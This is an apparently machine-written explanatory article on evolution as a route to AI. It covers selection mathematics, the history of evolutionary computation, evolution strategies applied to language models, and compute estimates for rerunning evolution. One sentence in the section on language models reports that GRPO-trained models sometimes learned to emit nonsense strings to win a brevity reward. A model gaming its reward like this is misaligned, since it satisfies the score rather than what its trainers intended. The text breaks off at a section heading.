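# Evolution by competition and cooperation as a route to artificial intelligence, and its limits

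## Evolution as an algorithm

Evolution by natural selection is the process in which inherited traits become more common in a population because their bearers leave more descendants. It produced every known organism, including humans and their intelligence. Since the 1950s researchers have also run the process on computers. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that improves candidate solutions to a problem by repeatedly varying them, testing them and keeping the better ones. Engineers mostly use such programs to find better designs, but some researchers have wanted to use them to create intelligent machines. They reasoned that evolution had already produced intelligence without anyone understanding how intelligence works, so a computer that repeats the process might produce it too. Whether it would, and whether people could control the result, depends a lot on how the process works.

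### What evolution needs

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
- The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment (differential reproduction).
- Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

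A population evolves as long as all three conditions hold. The conditions don't require genes. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of chromosomes, other parts of the cell or culture. The conditions don't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, neither hinders the other, but a strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the population.

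Evolution does not require living things. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the four building blocks of RNA (a molecule that can carry genetic information) with an enzyme that copies it, and added one RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, and the mutants that were copied fastest came to outnumber the rest. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, if the ingredients held out, a mutant that started as one molecule in a thousand would be in the majority after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

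In biology, a variant's fitness is how many descendants it leaves relative to other variants. The chemical in the test tube is a selection pressure, which is any feature of the environment that makes variants with some traits leave more descendants than others. As the RNA shows, fitness depends on the environment, so a variant can lose its fitness when the environment changes.

### The arithmetic of selection

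Suppose a variant makes up 1% of a large population and leaves 10% more offspring per generation than the ordinary type. The ratio of variant to ordinary individuals starts at 1 to 99, and each generation multiplies it by 1.1. The two types are level when

$$1.1^t = 99, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.1} \approx 48.2$$

so the variant reaches half the population in about 48 generations. For much of that time there is little to see: after 24 generations the variant is still only at 9%. After 72 it is above 90%. Larger advantages work much faster. In the evening primrose, Lewontin reported, one kind of pollen outdoes another by 2.7 to 1, which would cut the frequency of the losing gene tenfold every 2.3 generations if nothing opposed it. (This arithmetic leaves out luck. A single new mutant with a 10% advantage will usually die out by chance in its first few generations.)

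The replicator equation generalises the example to any number of types:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f}), \qquad \bar{f} = \sum_i x_i f_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of type $i$ in the population, $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which that share changes, $f_i$ is the type's fitness and $\bar{f}$ is the population's average fitness. A type's share grows at a rate equal to its present share times the gap between its fitness and the average. Because the equation treats time as continuous, a variant with a fitness advantage of 0.1 grows from 1% to half of the population in 46 generations instead of 48.

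Fitness in this equation can depend on the other types in the population. In the standard example, animals called Hawks fight over a prize and animals called Doves back down. Suppose the prize adds 2 to fitness and a serious injury subtracts 4. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gains 2 and the Dove gains nothing. Two Hawks lose 1 each on average, and two Doves gain 1 each on average. Hawks therefore do better than Doves when Hawks are rare and worse when they are common, so the population settles at half Hawks and half Doves.

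The replicator equation contains no mutation, so a type with a share of zero stays at zero. The equation describes how existing types are sorted, not how new ones arise. In its usual form, it also assumes that all differences in reproduction come from the encounters between types. Users often forget this assumption, according to Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*. If one type also grows faster when left alone, and the population cannot grow without bound, the shares no longer follow a replicator equation, and a strategy that loses every encounter can still survive.

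The Price equation, which the chemist turned evolutionary theorist George Price derived around 1970, tracks the average of a trait instead of the shares of types. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in essentially this form:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

The trait $z_i$ can be anything measurable about parent $i$. The parent's fitness $w_i$ is scaled so that the population average is 1, and $\Delta z_i$ is the difference in the trait between the parent and its offspring. The change in the trait's average over one generation is the covariance between the trait and fitness (selection) plus the fitness-weighted average change from parent to offspring (transmission).

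In the worked example, $z$ is 1 for carriers of the variant and 0 for everyone else. With perfect copying, the transmission term is zero. Selection adds about 0.1 percentage points to the variant's share in the first generation and about 2.4 points once the variant is at half, because the covariance grows with the amount of variation, which is greatest when the population is evenly split. If 9% of the variant's offspring revert to the ordinary type through copying errors, transmission exactly cancels selection at a share of 1%, and the variant remains there indefinitely.

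That result casts doubt on Lewontin's later claim, quoted in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, that the three conditions are necessary and sufficient. The stalled population has variation, differential reproduction and a fair degree of heredity, but its average does not move. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) thought Lewontin's summary perhaps the most cited of its kind, but still offered two replacements for it. In practice, selection has to be strong enough to overcome copying errors, in programs as much as in RNA.

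Critics dispute the value of the Price equation because it follows from definitions alone. They have likened it to a footballer's claim that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner agrees that the equation predicts nothing without a model of the particular case, but he defends it as a definition of selection general enough to cover non-living things, which is how it is used here.

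### The loop

An evolutionary algorithm builds the three conditions into a program. The programmer first chooses how to write a candidate down as data, say as a string of binary digits that encodes the settings of the pumps and heaters in a chemical plant. The programmer also writes a fitness function, a score that decides which variants reproduce. The rest is a loop, which Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, set out in a general form that covers most versions:

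1. Fill a population with candidates, often random ones.
2. Score each candidate with the fitness function.
3. Make offspring by recombination, which joins parts of two parents. Cut 11110000 and 00001111 in the middle, and the left half of one with the right half of the other gives 11111111.
4. Mutate the offspring, for instance by flipping each digit with a small probability.
5. Score the offspring.
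6. Select the next generation, either from the offspring alone or from offspring and parents together.
7. Go back to step 3, and stop when the result is good enough or the time runs out.

Some versions skip recombination and rely on mutation. Programs normally make more offspring than they keep, so that selection can discard some. Keeping the parents in the pool ensures that the best candidate so far is not lost. Discarding them can make the population worse for a while, which sometimes helps when scores are noisy.

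The loop needs some way of obtaining a score, but this can be a simulation or a physical experiment rather than a formula. Bäck and colleagues counted this flexibility among the main strengths of the approach.

Nature has no step 2, because no one scores a bacterium before it divides. Its fitness is the record of the descendants it left. A computer can run evolution that way as well. The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli did so in the 1950s with populations of whole numbers, and his *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* gives a version simple enough to do on squared paper. It starts with some numbers in a row. In each generation, a positive number is copied into the row below, that many squares to the right, and a negative number is copied to the left in the same way. Under the mutation rule, when two numbers land on the same square, the square gets their sum minus whatever stood directly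 above it. Some numbers persist under these rules and others vanish, although nothing in the program specifies which should survive.

Selection can work in two ways. People can define what counts as better with a fitness function, and the population then moves towards whatever scores well. Or survival can be the only test, in which case people set at most the rules of the world, and whatever lasts counts as better. This is a large part of the difference between breeding AI systems and letting them evolve uncontrolled.

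Barricelli thought his squared-paper world was limited because the numbers stayed plain numbers however often they mutated. He argued that genes have the same problem, since a single gene typically has only a few possible states and selection can only pick the best of them. His solution was to have genes associate. If each of $n$ genes has two states, together they make $2^n$ possible organisms, so several thousand genes give selection plenty to choose from. He therefore wrote rules under which numbers needed one another to reproduce. Ashford, Sakallioglu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Symbiogenesis* that evolutionary computation still largely lacks this ingredient, the lasting merger of separate replicators into a new whole.

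### Competition and cooperation

Competition and cooperation can be defined without mentioning motives. Two agents compete if each leaves fewer descendants because the other is there, and cooperate if each leaves more. If one gains and the other loses, the relation is parasitism or predation. Tarnita and Traulsen classify relations between species in the same way, using a pair of signs: plus and plus for mutualism, plus and minus for parasitism, and minus and minus for competition.

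The test has to use numbers of descendants, not shares of the population. Shares add up to one, so when two types make up the whole population, one can gain share only if the other loses it, and the two could never cooperate. The two bacterial strains in plentiful broth do not affect each other's numbers, so by this definition they do not compete, even though one strain's share of the population steadily grows as the other's shrinks.

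Game theorists use "cooperator" a little differently, for an individual whose behaviour benefits a partner at some disadvantage to itself. The relation between a cooperator and a defector, who takes the benefit and gives nothing, is parasitism or, in some cases, competition. Both sides gain only when both are cooperators.

The plain loop above scores each candidate separately, so candidates compete only for places in the next generation. They affect each other more when their scores depend on one another, for example if they play against each other. In coevolution, each population's fitness depends on another population that is also evolving, so the target changes as the populations change.

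### The early history

The link between evolution and machine intelligence is about as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950), in the essay that introduced the imitation game, proposed building a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He did not expect the first child program to be a good one, so the experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution, because survival is a slow way to measure an advantage and because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a mutation to fix it. He admitted that his own experiments with a child machine had little success.

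Barricelli ran his evolution experiments on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in the spring of 1953. He published his account in an obscure Italian journal the next year, but it wasn't available in English until the translation, Barricelli (2026), *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*. Taylor and Bianchi (2026), in *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli’s “Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione”*, know of no earlier publication of experiments in computational evolution. Few people followed up Barricelli's work. According to Taylor, Dorin and Korb, in *Digital Genesis*, most work over the next thirty years used evolution for optimisation rather than to see what it would produce if left running.

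Three groups developed that work largely independently. Lawrence Fogel aimed to produce intelligence from the start. Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965), in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, evolved finite-state machines, simple abstract devices that turn a sequence of input symbols into a sequence of outputs. The usual task was to predict the next symbol. A random mutation turned a parent machine into an offspring, both were tested on the symbols seen so far, and the higher scorer became the next parent. In Berlin in 1964, the students Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel wanted to find low-drag shapes in a wind tunnel, and their work led to evolution strategies. John Holland's genetic algorithms, which Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, dates to 1975, emphasised recombining strings of binary digits. Holland meant them as a general model of adaptation,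 but optimisation soon became by far their largest use. Bäck and colleagues recall that the three groups had little contact until the early 1990s, and slow computers held all of them back.

### Intelligence and control

Fogel's task of predicting symbols captures part of intelligence, which from here on means the ability to predict what happens in many different environments and to turn those predictions into actions that reach goals. Intelligence comes in degrees and need not resemble human thought. A program that is excellent at only one task has little of it.

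An evolved agent is controllable to the extent that people can choose what it is selected for, predict how it acts outside tests, and correct or stop it. People can have some of these abilities without the others. Barricelli wrote every rule of his worlds and could halt the computer whenever he liked, but he had to run the experiment to find out which numbers would survive. Lewontin described cancer as natural selection among the cells of a body, in which the fastest dividers crowd out the rest. No one chose that selection pressure, but doctors can add another with radiation and chemotherapy, which lower the fitness of dividing cells and so offer an incomplete way of stopping the process.

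Turing recognized early that learning machines would be difficult to predict. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what it will do. He expected this to be most true of the later education of a machine developed from a well-tried design.

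## How mutation and selection search, and what the search costs

A programmer can run an evolutionary algorithm without knowing why one candidate scores higher than another, but the scores are the only guidance the search gets. Each test returns a single number, which is very little information when the candidate is a neural network with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does). Such a search can still work at that size if the network has already learned a lot by other means, though until recently most researchers thought it hopeless. The main evidence that it can work when starting from nothing is still natural evolution, which took billions of years.

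### Estimating a slope from random noise

An evolution strategy adds random noise to a vector of numbers and moves the vector towards the noise that scored well. In Rechenberg's original version, one parent had one offspring and the better of the two survived. The modern version tests many offspring, discards them all, and shifts the parent in a direction that depends on all their scores. Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI used the modern version in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) to train networks that play Atari games and control simulated robots.

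Let $\theta$ be the network's $d$ parameters and $F(\theta)$ its score. The method maximises a blurred version of the score:

$$J(\theta) = \mathrm{E}\,[F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)]$$

Each entry of the noise vector $\varepsilon$ is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the mutations. $J$ is therefore the average score of a cloud of mutants centred on $\theta$. To find out which way to move the cloud, write $x = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon$ for a mutant and $p_\theta(x)$ for the density of the cloud at $x$:

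$$J(\theta) = \int F(x)\,p_\theta(x)\,dx, \qquad p_\theta(x) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Moving $\theta$ does not change the score of any particular mutant. It only changes how often that mutant turns up. The derivative of the density with respect to $\theta$ is $p_\theta(x)\,(x-\theta)/\sigma^2$, which equals $p_\theta(x)\,\varepsilon/\sigma$, so

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{E}\,[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon] \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

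The right-hand side is the update. The program draws $n$ noise vectors, scores the $n$ mutants they produce, multiplies each vector by its mutant's score, averages the results, and adds a small multiple of that average to $\theta$.

A one-parameter case shows why this recovers a slope. Suppose the score rises by 3 for each unit of $\theta$, so that $F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon) \approx F(\theta) + 3\sigma\varepsilon$. Multiplying by $\varepsilon$ and dividing by $\sigma$ gives $F(\theta)\varepsilon/\sigma + 3\varepsilon^2$. Since $\varepsilon$ averages 0 and $\varepsilon^2$ averages 1, the expression averages 3, which is the slope.

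Most neural networks learn by backpropagation instead. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network to compute the gradient (the slope with respect to every parameter) in one pass. It needs a score with usable derivatives and memory for the intermediate results. An evolution strategy needs only the scores, so it also works when the score has no usable derivatives, such as a game result or a count of correct answers. It's also easy to spread over many computers, because a machine that has the others' random seeds can reconstruct their noise vectors, so the machines only have to exchange scores. With 1,440 parallel workers, Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. On most Atari games they matched a standard reinforcement-learning method, but used three to ten times as much data.

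### Why the noise grows

The estimate is right on average, but the estimate from any single mutant is very inaccurate. On a straight slope with gradient $g$, one mutant contributes $(g\cdot\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon$ once the parent's score is subtracted. The average of this is $g$, but its expected squared length is $(d+2)\|g\|^2$. *Randomized gradient-free methods in convex optimization* (2022) gives a factor of exactly $d$ for a similar estimate that uses random directions of fixed length. Both factors grow with $d$ because a random mutation moves the network in all $d$ directions at once, and only one of them is uphill.

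Averaging over $n$ mutants keeps the uphill part of the movement and shrinks the sideways part by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The sideways part is then about $\sqrt{d/n}$ times as large as the uphill part, where $d$ is the number of parameters. With 7 billion parameters and 30 mutants, it is about 15,000 times as large.

Salimans and colleagues partly answered this worry by arguing that the difficulty depends on how many directions affect the problem, which can be far fewer than the number of parameters. For example, giving a linear model two copies of every input doubles its parameters but makes the problem no harder. In 2017, nobody knew whether this would be enough to make the method work with billions of parameters.

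### Evolution strategies on language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) evolved all the parameters of seven existing language models, which had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters each, with a population of only 30. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. Given 100, 50, 6 and 3 and the target 950, a correct answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the results with those of PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods that use backpropagation to make high-scoring answers more likely. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with the better of two settings for GRPO.

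| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All methods got the same number of evaluations. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement-learning settings for each model but used one fixed setting for evolution. In a second task, they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for short answers. GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols. The evolution strategy did not, perhaps because it maximises the average score of many models with slightly different parameters, and a trick that works for only a few of them does not raise that average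 much.

How can 30 mutants be enough? In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), a group that overlaps with the original team, tracked the mutants during training. For most of a run, every mutant scored worse than its parent, yet the parent kept improving.

Their explanation is that in a space with billions of dimensions, random noise vectors all have almost the same length. Every mutant therefore pays about the same penalty for having moved away from a good spot. What still differs between mutants is how far each happened to go uphill, so the ranking of the bad mutants contains the information. The sideways movement costs something only where the score curves downwards, and a pretrained model has so many directions that hardly affect the score that the cost is small. In their model, the expected gain from one step is the gain from moving uphill minus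 a penalty of

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}(Q)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $N$ the population and $\mathrm{tr}(Q)$ the total downward curvature over all directions. A larger population shrinks the penalty but leaves the uphill gain as it was. Once the penalty is negligible, more mutants add nothing, and on a small Sudoku task with a 7-billion-parameter model that happened at a population of about 30.

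Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 mutants, scaled down to the size of a normal step. This made progress, but clearly less than the weighted average. Natural selection has no equivalent of that average. If every offspring is worse than its parent, the lineage declines, because it has to continue from one of them. Evolution strategies use mutation and differential success, as biological evolution does, but at this scale they behave more like a noisy way of computing a gradient.

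The right population size is disputed. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that on school mathematics problems, a 0.5-billion-parameter model got worse in late training with 8 or 16 mutants but kept improving with 32 or 64. Models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters were much less sensitive to population size. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, got improvements with a population of two. They blame many failures of small populations on the usual rescaling of scores to a fixed spread. With two mutants, rescaling turns any difference between their scores, however small, into plus one and minus one, so a lucky guess on one question counts as much as a real improvement.

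### What independent teams found

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reran the comparison with the same evolution code and a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, usually by three or four points. The two studies have two models in common, so their Countdown scores can be compared. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO reached 14.8% in the original study and 56.4% in this one, while evolution went from 37.3% to 53.0%. On the small Llama model, evolution scored about the same in both (16.8% and 15.2%), but GRPO went from 14.5% to 37.6%. The evaluation protocols may differ, but much of evolution's original advantage probably came from a weak GRPO baseline.

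Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found evolution slightly ahead again. With a newer 4-billion-parameter model and 300 steps, evolution beat GRPO on all four tasks, including by 78.6% to 74.5% on Countdown and 76.5% to 74.9% on chemistry questions. Still, the two methods look roughly level on the task they are trained on.

Evolution and GRPO differ in how they affect the model's other skills. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and kept testing an older skill, choosing the sensible continuation of a short text. Under evolution, the model had almost finished learning Countdown after about 200 steps, but the older skill kept deteriorating and ended roughly 10% below its best level. It stayed stable under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues trained on four tasks in a row, using 100 steps of evolution on each because 300 steps damaged performance on the earlier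 tasks. Scores on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution and rose to 78.3% under GRPO, but a test of following instructions showed the opposite pattern.

The sideways movement explains the drift. If almost all of each step is noise in directions that don't affect the score, the model wanders like a random walker, and its squared distance from the start should be

$$\|\Delta\theta\|^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

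after $T$ steps. Putting in the settings of Hoy and colleagues ($\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$, $d \approx 4\times10^9$) gives a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the same model by 1.0 and 1.8. So people chose the score, and the model did improve on it, but the process also changed many things that nobody was scoring. That makes an evolved model harder to predict outside its tests.

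### Cheaper mutants, and starting from random numbers

Testing many mutants of a large model is slow because each one has its own full set of parameters. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, got around this with a method called EGGROLL. Most parameters of a neural network sit in large tables of numbers (matrices). Instead of drawing separate noise for every entry of an $m \times n$ matrix, EGGROLL draws two thin matrices and multiplies them:

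$$E = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}\,AB^{\top}$$

Here $A$ is $m \times r$, $B$ is $n \times r$, and $r$ can be as low as 1. With $r = 1$, mutating a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. All the mutants can then share the slow multiplication by the parent's matrix, and each adds only a correction that takes little compute. Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold increase in training speed for billion-parameter models with large populations. Averaging many of these low-rank mutations gives an update that is not itself restricted to low rank.

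Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that where the score is locally a straight slope, restricting the noise this way raises the variance of the estimated direction of improvement by only 0.098% at a width of 4,096. They also cut the number of tests per noise vector from two to one. In fourteen experiments with models of up to 14 billion parameters, this change improved on EGGROLL eleven times and was never significantly worse.

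In Sarkar and colleagues' own tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% on Countdown, against 23% for GRPO with the same hardware and time. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13% to 30% on the problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition. Like all the language models so far, this model had learned to read, write and calculate before evolution began. Dailey and colleagues found that a sizeable fraction of random mutations improve such a model at the start of a run, so selection has improvements to choose from at the first step.

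Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from random numbers, and here large populations worked best. A population of two did much worse than larger ones, and the best result came from the largest they tried, 1,048,576. That model predicted text slightly better than a network of similar dimensions that they trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step (3.40 bits per character-sized unit against 3.58, where lower is better), but it used about 180 times as much processor time. The two networks had different designs, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the extra computation needed to train without gradients, and nobody knows how it changes for a large model.

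### When there is no slope

Everything so far depends on small changes making small differences to the score. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan (1987), studies a case where almost all changes make no difference. Their imaginary animal has 20 switches in its brain. One combination out of $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, is useful, and all the others are equally useless. An animal with 19 switches right does no better than one with none, so selection can't favor animals that are closer to the right combination. A population of 1,000 random animals would contain that combination about once in a thousand generations, and sexual reproduction would usually break it up straight away.

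Hinton and Nowlan then let the animals learn. Each gene could fix its switch correctly, fix it wrongly, or leave it open. At the start a quarter of the genes were correct, a quarter wrong and half open. During its life an animal made up to 1,000 random guesses at its open switches, and stopped if it hit the right combination. Its fitness was

$$1 + \frac{19\,n}{1000}$$

where $n$ is the number of guesses it had left.

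An animal with even one wrongly fixed switch can never succeed. The chance of having none is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, which is three animals in a population of 1,000. These three average about 13 open switches, and each has roughly an 18% chance of guessing right in time. A random population therefore contains about one successful animal every two generations, compared with one every thousand generations without learning.

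Learning also creates a slope in fitness. Among animals with no wrong switches, average fitness is 1.3 with 15 switches open, 7.9 with 10 open and 19.4 with 5 open. Fitness rises because each additional correct gene roughly halves the time an animal needs to find the rest. In the simulation, correct genes spread and wrong ones soon almost vanished. Many switches stayed open, because an animal that can quickly guess the last few settings gains little from inheriting them.

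Animals did not pass on what they had learned, so their offspring inherited the same open switches and had to guess again. Learning helped only because it changed which animals had offspring, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. The blur in an evolution strategy has a similar effect, because it scores a point by what lies around it. Both methods have limits. Hinton and Nowlan's model assumed that animals could recognise the right combination when they hit it, and with 60 switches instead of 20, the chance of an animal being born with none set wrong would fall to about three in a hundred million. But real animals learn much better than by guessing blindly, which presumably makes the search easier.

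### The argument from our own existence

People have long asked whether a search like this could reach human-level intelligence from nothing. Those who say yes usually point out that evolution already did. They argue that if a mechanical process without foresight could do it, engineers, who can look ahead, should be able to do it too, and probably faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec made versions of this argument from the 1970s on, and the philosopher David Chalmers gave it a careful form in 2010.

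This is hard to fault as an argument that artificial intelligence is possible, unless one thinks that something about biological brains can't be reproduced in a machine. It is a much weaker argument that people could build it soon, because evolution searched across an entire planet.

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on this in 2012. They estimated that the world's animals, mostly insects, have about $10^{25}$ neurons between them at any time. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To simulate a billion years of that within one year, a computer would need

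$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times 10^{3} = 10^{37}$$

operations per second. Depending on how much detail a neuron needs, their range ran from $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed about $10^{16}$. The wiki entry *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* gives their conclusion as more than a century of further progress at the pace of Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power about every two years.

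Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy used a similar figure to forecast when AI would transform the economy. Cotra multiplied about $10^{25}$ operations per second, for all nervous systems on Earth, by $10^{16}$ seconds, roughly the time since the first neurons. The result, about $10^{41}$ operations, was the "evolution anchor". It was the highest of the report's six estimates of how much computing would be needed, and Cotra gave it a weight of only 10%. With the simple neuron model, Shulman and Bostrom's numbers give about $3\times10^{44}$ operations, roughly 3,000 times as many, even though the two estimates start from much the same facts.

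### What a rerun would have to include

Both estimates count only nervous systems. Evolution also needs bodies and a world, which Earth provided but a simulation would have to compute. Simulating realistic physics, weather and food chains could easily take more computation than simulating the brains, though a crude world, if it were enough, might take almost none. No one knows how crude the world can be before minds stop becoming more complex, which is part of the unsolved problem of open-ended evolution.

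However, much of nature's computing was probably unnecessary. There were fewer than ten million people before farming, with under $10^{18}$ neurons between them, less than a ten-millionth of the animal total. Humans did not descend from insects, and selection on insects mostly had nothing to do with intelligence. An engineer could select directly for problem-solving, use short generations, and remove accidental deaths, which only add noise. Turing expected an experimenter to be faster than nature for similar reasons. An engineer could also average over all the mutants or use a language model to propose mutations, neither of which nature can do.

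Subtracting all of that from the total would be a mistake, however, because other species were our ancestors' food, predators and competitors, so their brains were part of the environment that shaped ours. Engineers would also need a way to measure intelligence before they could select for it directly. Still, an engineer would very likely need less than nature used to get the same result, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The $10^{41}$ figure is best read as a generous estimate of what one successful run would require.

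### Would we notice if we had been lucky?

These estimates cover only the one evolutionary history that we know succeeded, so they assume that one run would be enough. Suppose that only one in a million planets like Earth ever produces intelligent life. Every intelligent observer would still find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet, because observers don't arise on the others. Shulman and Bostrom raised this objection to the evolutionary argument. At those odds, an engineer should expect to need about a million runs, and the estimate would rise from $10^{41}$ to $10^{47}$.

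What we can infer from our existence about how easily intelligence evolves depends on a disputed rule of reasoning. If you treat yourself as a random pick from all the observers that exist, "intelligence is easy" and "intelligence is rare" both predict that you will find yourself on a planet where it evolved, so your existence doesn't favour either. A rival rule gives a hypothesis extra weight in proportion to the number of observers it implies. If "easy" implies a million times as many observers as "rare", this rule favours it by a million to one. Critics object that nobody should be able to settle such a question just by noticing that they exist.

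The timing of our evolution offers some evidence that depends less on this dispute. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared about 5 billion years into the Sun's 10-billion-year stable life. It is odd that the time we took to evolve is so close to the lifetime of a star, since the two seemed unrelated. If intelligence normally evolved quickly, Carter argued, we should have found ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it normally takes far longer than a star lasts, the rare successes will tend to come late, as ours did. Carter concluded that our history included one or two "hard steps", which are necessary events expected to take longer than the time available.

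If there were $n$ equally hard steps, the chance of completing all of them by time $t$ grows roughly as $t^n$. On the planets that succeed within a window of length $T$, the average finishing time is then

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,T$$

One step gives a finish halfway through the window, which fits Carter's figures. Later models of the Earth have the biosphere dying in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, well before the Sun does. We would then have arrived 70 to 80% of the way through, which suggests two to four steps. (This is one data point, so it does not pin down $n$ very well.)

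*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) collects candidate hard steps from eight publications. All eight list the origin of life and of *Homo sapiens*. Six include cells with a nucleus, five include photosynthesis that releases oxygen, and four include animals with many cells. The usual reason for calling these steps hard is that each seems to have happened only once. Image-forming eyes, by contrast, evolved perhaps 40 times, so nobody thinks they are improbable.

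Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps at all. They mainly object to Carter's assumption that biology alone set the pace of evolution. If the early Earth was uninhabitable for complex cells and animals, these could not have appeared until the environment changed, and such changes take geological time. That would explain why humans appeared late. A step might also look unique without being improbable, for example if other lineages took it too but then died out. Mills and colleagues claim only to have a testable alternative that explains the same coincidence, not to have refuted the hard-steps model.

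The two views imply very different amounts of computation for a simulation. If Mills and colleagues are right, much of those billions of years was waiting time, which a programmer can skip by starting with a habitable world. But even if some early steps were hard, most of them would not add to the computing estimates, which begin with the first nervous systems. A simulation that starts there already has life, photosynthesis, complex cells and animals.

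The evidence is better for the remaining stretch, from simple brains to human ones. Slides by Shulman cite octopuses, crows and elephants, which separately evolved considerable intelligence from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. Our existence guarantees intelligence only in our own lineage, so these other cases suggest that getting from a flatworm to a crow is probably not very hard, unless the flatworm's nervous system was itself a lucky design that could grow into something better. Any remaining hard step would lie between crow or chimpanzee intelligence and ours. Only one lineage took that step, so we can learn little about its difficulty by comparing species.

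### How developers got there instead

The forecasts of 2012 and 2020 are now mostly of historical interest, because no one reached today's AI by rerunning evolution. Developers trained current language models by backpropagation, first to predict enormous amounts of human-written text and then with reinforcement learning on tasks and human preferences. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about $5\times10^{26}$ operations to train its model Grok 4 in 2025. Cotra's evolution anchor is about 200 trillion times larger.

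The gap does not show that the anchor was too high for what it measured, because language models learn from text written by people who already had evolved brains and thousands of years of culture. Much of evolution's work therefore came with the training data. No one yet knows how much compute it would take to do without that inheritance, and few developers have a reason to find out, since gradient methods need so much less.

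## Competition between evolving agents

A fixed test stops being useful once the whole population does well on it, so someone has to keep writing harder ones. Competition can remove that need, because the test gets harder as the opponents improve. Researchers have used this idea since Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, and it is behind some of the best-known results in AI. But competing agents can also keep beating each other forever without any of them getting better, and much of the research is about how to prevent that.

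### How an opponent sets the lessons

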